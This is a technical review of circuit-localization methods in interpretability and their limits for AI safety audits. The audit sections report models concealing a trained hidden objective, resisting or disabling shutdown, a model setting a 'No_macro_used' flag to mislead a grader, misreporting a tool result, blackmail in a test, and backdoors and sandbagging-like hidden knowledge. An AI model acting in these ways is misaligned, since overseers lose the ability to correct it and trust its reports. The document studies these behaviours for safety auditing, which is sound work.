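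Wu and Barez searched for the circuit a model uses to answer a single question. On astronomy exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits found with EAP-IG had to include about 100,000 connections, or 26% of the model's total, to beat a random selection. When they also searched paraphrases of each question and kept the best circuit, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an exam question, on average. The large circuits therefore reflected a weakness of the search method more than the complexity of the questions. However, keeping the best of many circuits takes more compute and can favour one that scores well by luck.

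### How prompts change the circuit

Zhang and Nanda's comparison on IOI showed that the corrupted prompt partly determines which components patching finds. For example, if a researcher corrupts a multiple-choice question by changing only the option letters, patching will mainly find components that handle letters.

The effect is sometimes smaller. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tested several kinds of corruption on models of protein sequences, which have to recognise repeated segments. The choice of corruption changed the size of the circuit more than the mechanism, and the circuits found with one corruption were largely contained in those found with the others. But recognising a repeat is a narrow task, so there may be few alternative mechanisms to find.

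The wording of a prompt can also affect which circuit researchers find. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text. Rewording the instructions changed the circuit about as much as drawing new examples did. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found with the original and reworded instructions had an edge overlap of 75%, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. At its lowest, the overlap was about the same as between circuits for different rating tasks.

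Rai, Geva and Yao tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of versions in three models. Each version's circuit worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one circuit did in 86, and neither did in 7. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Its prompts list several objects and the box each one is in, and the model must name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

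Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

A single circuit can also score well on faithfulness when its dataset contains several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao found separate circuits for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then mixed the two datasets and searched for a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of its edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both.

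One proposal is to group examples by their edge scores before averaging, then find one circuit for each group. EAP-IG already scores every example, so the grouping itself takes little extra compute. Under this proposal, the groups are hypotheses that still need testing.

Wu and colleagues, who found two groups of templates with almost separate circuits, are more pessimistic. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. In one of their examples, they patched a circuit in a way that should have encouraged plural verbs, but on a different sentence the patch encouraged singular ones. Models trained to have mostly zero weights didn't solve the problem. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did the circuits for different tasks.

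### Paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts

Spectral Circuit Analysis, the method in *Beyond Patching*, ranks components without a corrupted prompt. It looks for what stays the same when the wording changes, in four steps:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts. For every paraphrase, compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, then average the five gradients.
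2. Divide the weights into blocks, with one attention block and one MLP block per layer.
3. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the 100 averaged gradients.
4. Score each component by how consistent its block's gradients are and how much the component contributes to those directions.

The score for component $u$ in block $B$ is

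$$I(u) = \left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_{i,B}}{\|g_{i,B}\|}\right\| \cdot \frac{\|U_u\|_F^2}{d_u}$$

where $g_{i,B}$ is the averaged gradient for prompt $i$, $N$ is the number of prompts, $U_u$ is the component's part of the main directions and $d_u$ is its number of weights. The first factor is 1 if every prompt's gradient points the same way. For two prompts, it is 0.71 if the gradients are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

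The researchers checked the rankings against the IOI heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand. In the main result for GPT-2 small, all ten top-ranked heads were in that circuit, and the average over three random seeds was 9.3. The top 26 heads included 16 of the circuit's 26, and extending the list to 50 added fewer than two more. The method ranked name movers and S-inhibition heads slightly higher than EAP-IG did, but it missed many induction and duplicate token heads, which act earlier. Its average precision, which summarises the whole ranking, was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods.

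It performed about as well as the EAP methods on nine of the twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and on six in Pythia-160M. It needed more heads on three others and gave erratic results on the object-colour task. On the two greater-than tasks, every method's scores were unstable because the clean and corrupted results were too close together.

It isn't clear how much the paraphrases help. Average precision on indirect object identification (IOI) was 0.677 with two paraphrases per prompt and 0.651 with fifteen. The comparison didn't include prompts with only one wording, so it doesn't show whether paraphrases improve on ordinary prompts.

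The method also still requires work to prepare prompts. A language model drafted the paraphrase templates, and the researchers checked each one by hand. Every paraphrase had to keep the original's last token and avoid words that hinted at the answer. The loss usually still compares a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers also used clean and corrupted pairs to evaluate the rankings, so they haven't tested the method on a behaviour that lacks matched pairs, where it would be most useful.

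The method relies on gradients from the intact model, so it should also miss the redundant heads that ordinary gradients miss. Memory is another limit. A run on GPT-2 small took up to three minutes but needed about 130 GB to store the gradients. Storing them for a model with 7 billion parameters would take roughly 10 terabytes.

### Errors in balanced parentheses

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models close parentheses in code, a behaviour for which compute limited the circuit search. For example, `print(str(str(454` needs three closing parentheses, which the tokenizers of all seven tested models treat as a single token. The models had 124 million to 7 billion parameters and often failed when the code needed three or four closing parentheses.

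In their main analysis, the researchers measured what each head and neuron contributed directly to the logits. For comparison, they also searched for circuits with activation patching, but only among attention heads. They kept every MLP block in the circuit because searching the neurons too would have taken too much compute. Edge attribution patching and similar approximations would have needed less, but in preliminary tests the circuits they produced weren't faithful enough.

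The restriction makes the faithfulness scores hard to interpret. For a single closing parenthesis in GPT-2 small, a circuit with one head at one token position scored 0.96, but it also contained all the MLP blocks, so the score doesn't show how much that head contributed. The direct analysis suggests that neurons were worth examining. In CodeLlama-7B, 858 neurons and 34 heads favoured the right token at least 70% of the time on at least one version of the task. Even that analysis excluded neurons whose weights didn't strongly favour or suppress a closing-parenthesis token.

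Leaving out the neurons may not have mattered much for correcting the errors. Strengthening five heads in GPT-2 XL raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to about 100%, while strengthening 60 neurons didn't raise it. But a neuron can be necessary for a computation even if strengthening it doesn't improve the answer.

The researchers also couldn't study some of the most relevant cases, because the model had to answer the clean prompt correctly. All four GPT-2 models scored 0% on four parentheses, so the researchers couldn't search for a circuit there. But strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy to about 100%, so the model already had components that could produce the right answer.

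### The largest models tested

Researchers have patched much larger models than these, but usually in coarser units. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) patched the residual stream of Qwen3-235B one layer at a time. The table gives examples of large models for several methods.

| Method | Model | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Qwen3-235B | residual stream | *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* |
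| Attribution patching with exact checks | Qwen3-32B | MLP neurons | Zhang and colleagues |
| Edge circuits | Gemma-3-12B | connections | *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* |
| Distributed alignment search | Alpaca, 7 billion | learned directions | *Interpretability at Scale* |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | dictionary features | Lindsey and colleagues |
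| Spectral Circuit Analysis | Pythia-160M | heads and MLP weight matrices | *Beyond Patching* |

Results from one small model may not hold in another of the same size. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads. *Beyond Patching* traced the greater-than tasks mainly to two attention heads in GPT-2 small, but to five heads and an MLP component in Pythia-160M. Nine heads that seemed to serve many tasks were mostly in early layers in GPT-2 small and in late layers in Pythia-160M. Some of the difference may be noise, since the method was less reliable in Pythia-160M.

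### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A behaviour such as abandoning an approach can depend on thousands of tokens in this chain, so a researcher can't assume that examining one token position will reveal it.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports an effect that patching a single position missed. Qwen3-235B did better on a task that involved counting variables when 100 filler tokens before the answer were names of animals instead of Fibonacci numbers. The researchers copied activations from the animal tokens into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Patching a single position recovered none of the improvement, but patching the whole sequence in the early layers recovered over 90% of it, which suggests that several positions work together.

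Dura (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patches attention heads at successive positions and groups the effects by part of speech. He also patches sets of heads together and runs controls with activations from other questions and with random activations. He concludes that the heads supporting the reasoning are distributed. By contrast, *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder but patches only the final token, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so it can't trace how earlier steps affect later ones.

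The compute needed to test every position grows quickly with the length of the trace, because a longer trace has more positions to patch and each run takes longer. The table gives estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The estimates assume two operations per parameter per token and leave out the arithmetic inside attention.

| | 20 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heads to test, counting each position separately | 20,480 | 5.1 million |
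| Operations per forward pass | $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ | $8 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Operations to test every head on one prompt pair | $6.6 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Attention weights | 215,000 | 12.8 billion |

A trace 250 times as long therefore takes 62,500 times as much compute to test exactly. For one prompt pair, that is slightly more than the estimated compute for training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. The compute for attribution patching grows much more slowly, because it needs the same few passes whatever the length. But memory can be a problem, because the backward pass uses stored activations from every token. Methods that examine attention between pairs of positions have the quadratic growth shown in the table's last row.

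Researchers must also decide what to do when a patch changes the text. If they keep the original trace fixed, each test takes one forward pass but misses any effect that works by making the model write a different next step. If they let the model continue freely, it must regenerate the rest of the trace for every patch. With random sampling, they also need several continuations to separate the effect of the patch from chance.

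Matched pairs are also harder to build. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate synthetic pairs for each component of a reasoning step, such as choosing a premise. Each corrupted prompt changes a fact or rule but keeps the original format and length. Traces that a model writes freely usually differ in length and step order, so the same position in two traces may not correspond to the same part of the argument.

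## What safety audits need from localization

Safety auditors may start with a transcript in which something went wrong, or with only a new model that a company wants to release. They rarely start with a matched pair of prompts. They may be trying to discover a behaviour that no one has described, explain an incident, or argue that a dangerous mechanism is absent. A false negative matters more for some of these goals than for others.

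| Job | What the auditors start with | What a missed component does |
|---|---|---|
| Discover an unknown behaviour | a model and no particular suspicion | removes one clue among several |
| Explain a known incident | a transcript | leaves the explanation incomplete |
| Argue that a mechanism is absent | a description of the danger | can make the conclusion false |

Patching and its approximations can't start a search for unknown behaviours, because they require a behaviour to measure and a prompt that produces it. They are much better suited to explaining behaviours that researchers have already found.

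### What a verified shortlist can establish

Suppose a coding agent deletes a file the user asked it to keep, and the auditors reduce the incident to a single choice between a deletion command and a harmless one. They rank the neurons with attribution patching and verify the top 50. Patching those 50 together cuts the deletion command's lead from 3.0 logits to 0.9. The auditors don't know what causes the remaining 0.9, but the effect they measured is real. If most of these neurons respond to requests to tidy a folder, the auditors have a plausible cause, which they can test by rewording the request. Finding more neurons would add to this explanation but probably wouldn't overturn it.

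An argument for absence has to cover every set of components $S$ and every input $x$:

$$|I(S, x)| < \theta \quad \text{for all } S \text{ and all } x$$

Here $I(S, x)$ is the effect of patching the whole set $S$ on input $x$, and $\theta$ is the largest effect the auditors would tolerate. A verified shortlist covers a few sets, usually of one component each, on a few prompts. A single exception makes the claim false, and it is most likely to be among the components the auditors never tested.

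The statistical bound on missed effects doesn't close this gap because it covers only one component at a time. With a bound of 0.09 logits per neuron, the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small could together contribute over 3,300 logits if their effects add up, and more if they interact, as in an OR gate.

An audit can also miss a mechanism because none of its test prompts activate it. A component that becomes active only when a trigger phrase appears has zero effect on every other prompt, so measuring effects on those prompts more accurately won't reveal it. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

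### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can measure how well auditors discover hidden behavior by planting some in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this by training a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. The fictional study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was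 doing so.

An auditor wins by finding the common cause of the odd behaviors, which is that the model exploits what it has learned about errors in reward models. Noticing one of those behaviors, such as the chocolate, isn't enough. In the original game, three of four research teams found the objective. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data.

Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues praise this work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) but doubt that all of its successes would carry over to a real audit. A small share of the documents in the teams' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A later study by Bricken and colleagues, which used AI agents as the auditors, supports this concern. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model but failed with one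 whose training data lacked the synthetic documents.

### Descriptions instead of components

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that would work without the incriminating documents. Like a sparse dictionary, their natural language autoencoder reconstructs an activation, but it does so from a written description instead of a list of active features.

It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation from one layer in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to produce the original activation. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

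$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through sampled text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions.

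This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers began by fine-tuning both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as their scores rose. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a private code. But a score of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variance unexplained.

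For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At the $3 per hour assumed earlier, that is about $1,700, compared with an estimated $11,500 for the cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B. However, the autoencoder reads only one layer, and the $1,700 excludes the initial fine-tuning.

Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because every activation needs its own explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Exact patching of fine-grained components still takes far more compute. For a 5,000-token trace in a model with 8 billion parameters, writing all the explanations would take roughly $4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, about one ten-thousandth of what patching every head at every position would take. However, an explanation describes what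 an activation seems to contain, while patching measures what a component does to the output.

### What the descriptions added to the game

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the hidden-objective model with different sets of tools. They trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. Without access to the hidden-objective model's training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

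In a typical successful audit, the agent prompted the model to show one of its quirks, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read explanations for tokens across the response. Some explanations described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model bias, and it didn't reliably help the agent in any condition.

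The natural language autoencoder still raised the agents' win rate when they could search the full training data. But when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, text search worked well alone and the autoencoder's descriptions added nothing. Agents with this smaller corpus also did better than agents with all the data. Agents tended to expect the cause in the later stages of training and searched there when they could.

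The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. They mostly helped agents connect a quirk to its cause, even though the game was about discovery. Part of the measured gain may depend on the grading, because the researchers changed the rubric before scoring the runs, after finding that the earlier one gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of the researchers had graded by hand.

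The result also depended on localization. The researchers trained the autoencoder just before the model's midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias at that layer. With autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through the model, they often found mentions of individual biases but never the reward-model terms that revealed the objective. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know which layer to read and might have to train autoencoders at several.

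A win rate of 12% to 15% is an improvement for discovery, because a company can run many agents and investigate the reports that look promising. But when the agents find nothing, that is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective of this kind. If their agent would find an existing one 13.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, one audit that finds nothing lowers the probability to 8.8%. Ten independent audits that find nothing would lower it to 2.5%, but agents that use the same tool at the same layer will probably miss the same things.

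### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript the model replied in Russian, and the autoencoders' explanations referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

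This pattern suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. The researchers then found such examples in the training data. They had identified a likely cause without locating any specific head or neuron. Retraining the model without those examples would test this explanation more directly.

Descriptions and localization worked together in another case. The researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and it later attended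 more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's.

The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion is less secure than the rest because it relies on the lack of such references at earlier tokens, and an explanation can omit something that the activation contains.

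In the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers examined a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without macros. The model used a macro anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written that it intended to mislead anyone.

Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. They convert the original and edited texts back into activations and add the difference to the model's own activation. In a small experiment with Opus 4.6, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and was more effective than adding a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through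 the public version of the model.

In another experiment, editing the explanation of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6 but worked in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. As in the auditing game, the method worked best when the researchers already knew where to intervene.

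### Measuring suspicion that the model doesn't state

A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Auditors call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually detect it when the model writes about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for it in explanations from 50 random tokens per transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any of those explanations.

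By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never stated a suspicion. Anthropic reported awareness rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

No one can observe what the model represents about its situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. As expected, the measure rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic never raised the measure in eleven evaluations, although some decreases were within the noise. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something relevant. It is better suited to comparing evaluations than to estimating absolute rates, because the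 rule of counting any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

Computational demands affect the result here as well. If 1% of the tokens in a response carry signs of suspicion, a sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 60% of the time. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the measured rate of suspicion was lower than the rate at which the model wrote down its suspicions. Sparse sampling probably explains part of the difference, but even explanations of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it.

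The descriptions can also be false. One explanation cited a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Claims about the general theme of a text were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which they can check, and claims about a model's reasoning might follow other patterns. They acknowledge that a linear probe, or simply asking the model whether the transcript came from a test, might also detect awareness.

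### Neurons and trained-in behaviours

A developer who has an earlier version of a model can narrow the search by comparing the two versions. Shone and Dunlap, in work from the Anthropic Fellows Program in November 2026, compared fine-tuned open models with their base versions neuron by neuron. The fine-tuned models were model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known problem. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Others had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text generated by another model, even though the text seems unrelated to the trait.

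Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to find the neurons behind each trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that work from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. That reuse would help an auditor, because a description of a neuron's function before fine-tuning would still give some information about its role afterwards.

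Unlike patching, comparing the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version doesn't require a prompt that triggers the behaviour, so it can help auditors discover behaviours they don't already know about. But it shows only what changed between the two versions, so it wouldn't reveal a behaviour that the base model had already learned. A change spread thinly over many neurons could also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

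The same study also examined unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods it tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a knowledge test therefore doesn't establish a developer's claim that a model no longer has some dangerous knowledge.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a recent open model have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This makes neurons easier to describe, since a description can focus on those cases. But they also found a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a separate role related to tornadoes. An auditor who searches by label could miss a neuron whose label leaves out a rare but dangerous role.

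### Audits that didn't need a circuit

Auditors have also used much simpler methods to explain serious problems. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more effort to develop, didn't do better than this vector.

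The 0% result had looked like evidence that the misaligned behaviour was absent, but one intervention that took little compute refuted that. The 8% is harder to interpret because the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so adding or removing it could itself cause some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and his co-authors doubt that this happened but recommend checking for it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. They started by reading the model's chain of thought because they considered methods that examine its internals too resource-intensive to try first. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority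 over everything else, the model always complied.

This explanation meets the standard that matters for an incident, because it predicted a change that fixed the problem. But it didn't fully generalise to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. The Google DeepMind researchers couldn't investigate why because those models are closed source.

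These cases are a strong argument against requiring a complete circuit before acting on an incident. They are less relevant to mechanisms that don't show in a model's behaviour or writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with an implanted backdoor that may be unable to describe its trigger, even though methods that examine its internals can detect it. They don't know whether natural language autoencoders would find the trigger.

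Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, cites the system card released with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The card found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who repeated the Gemini investigation on these models might learn less from what they write.

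### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks, such as extracting a hidden goal from a model organism. It tries prompting, steering and probes first, and turns to complicated methods only when those fail.

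Time and compute were part of the reason. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that added complexity is a larger burden in work on frontier models, where experiments are slower and need more compute. They also see no sign that building models to be interpretable by design will become cheap enough for frontier use. But most of their reasons would remain if compute were free. They were disappointed with how much ambitious work had achieved, and found that existing methods struggled with long chains of thought and with models that act over many steps.

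Some of their reasons concern errors that also affect exact tests. They list self-repair, which keeps researchers from getting clean information through causal interventions, and the reconstruction error of dictionaries, which shows "no signs of going away". Nanda and Rushing had argued in 2024 that partial self-repair often does little harm to a ranking of components. The two positions are compatible because a useful ranking requires much less than a complete account of the model.

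The team thinks a network has some readable structure, which shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the tail or put limits on it. That is sensible for explaining incidents, where the main factors are usually enough. It is riskier for arguing that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because one made of many small contributions would be in the tail.

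Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Wiblin's account of an interview with him. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks the outlook is far better than he had feared, because researchers can study neurons directly and use AI agents to test explanations on a large scale. Agents would make researchers' time less of a constraint, but would still have to choose which combinations of components to test.

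Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in December 2026. It had mainly tried to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that isn't stated in a model's output and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

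Lindsey's main reasons are about urgency. Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so the company needs to find out why. He also expects observing models from the outside to become less reliable, which increases the need for methods that inspect activations.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from full reverse-engineering, but they disagree somewhat about the value of looking inside models. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team emphasised how much auditors could learn from a model's outputs. A year later, Anthropic's team argued that these outputs reveal less than they used to. If that trend continues, the case for using localization to explain incidents will get stronger, but localization will be no better at showing that a mechanism is absent.

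### A test that no one has run

The auditing game tests whether auditors can find a hidden objective, but no one knows exactly which components implement that objective. The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues includes a model with a known circuit, but that model is small and was trained for indirect object identification. No experiment at frontier scale appears to have planted redundant or distributed mechanisms and measured how often each localization method finds them. Without such an experiment, auditors can't estimate how likely they are to miss one of these mechanisms.

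A suitable experiment would give several copies of a model the same hidden behaviour through different kinds of mechanism. Some copies would depend on one component, some would have interchangeable backups, and some would spread the behaviour over thousands of neurons. Researchers might encourage backups by ablating random components while training in the behaviour, so that no single component becomes necessary. They would also have to confirm that each copy had the intended kind of mechanism, which requires the compute-intensive joint tests.

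Auditors who don't have this information would then apply each method with the same compute budget. The copies with a single component would show how often the gradient approximation fails. Exact tests of one component at a time would also fail on the copies with complete backups, so comparing them with the gradient methods would separate the error caused by gradients from the error caused by testing components one at a time. Unmodified copies would show how often a method reports a mechanism that isn't there.

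If a method found the planted mechanism in all of 20 independently trained copies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 copies with no misses, and the result would apply only to mechanisms similar to the planted ones.
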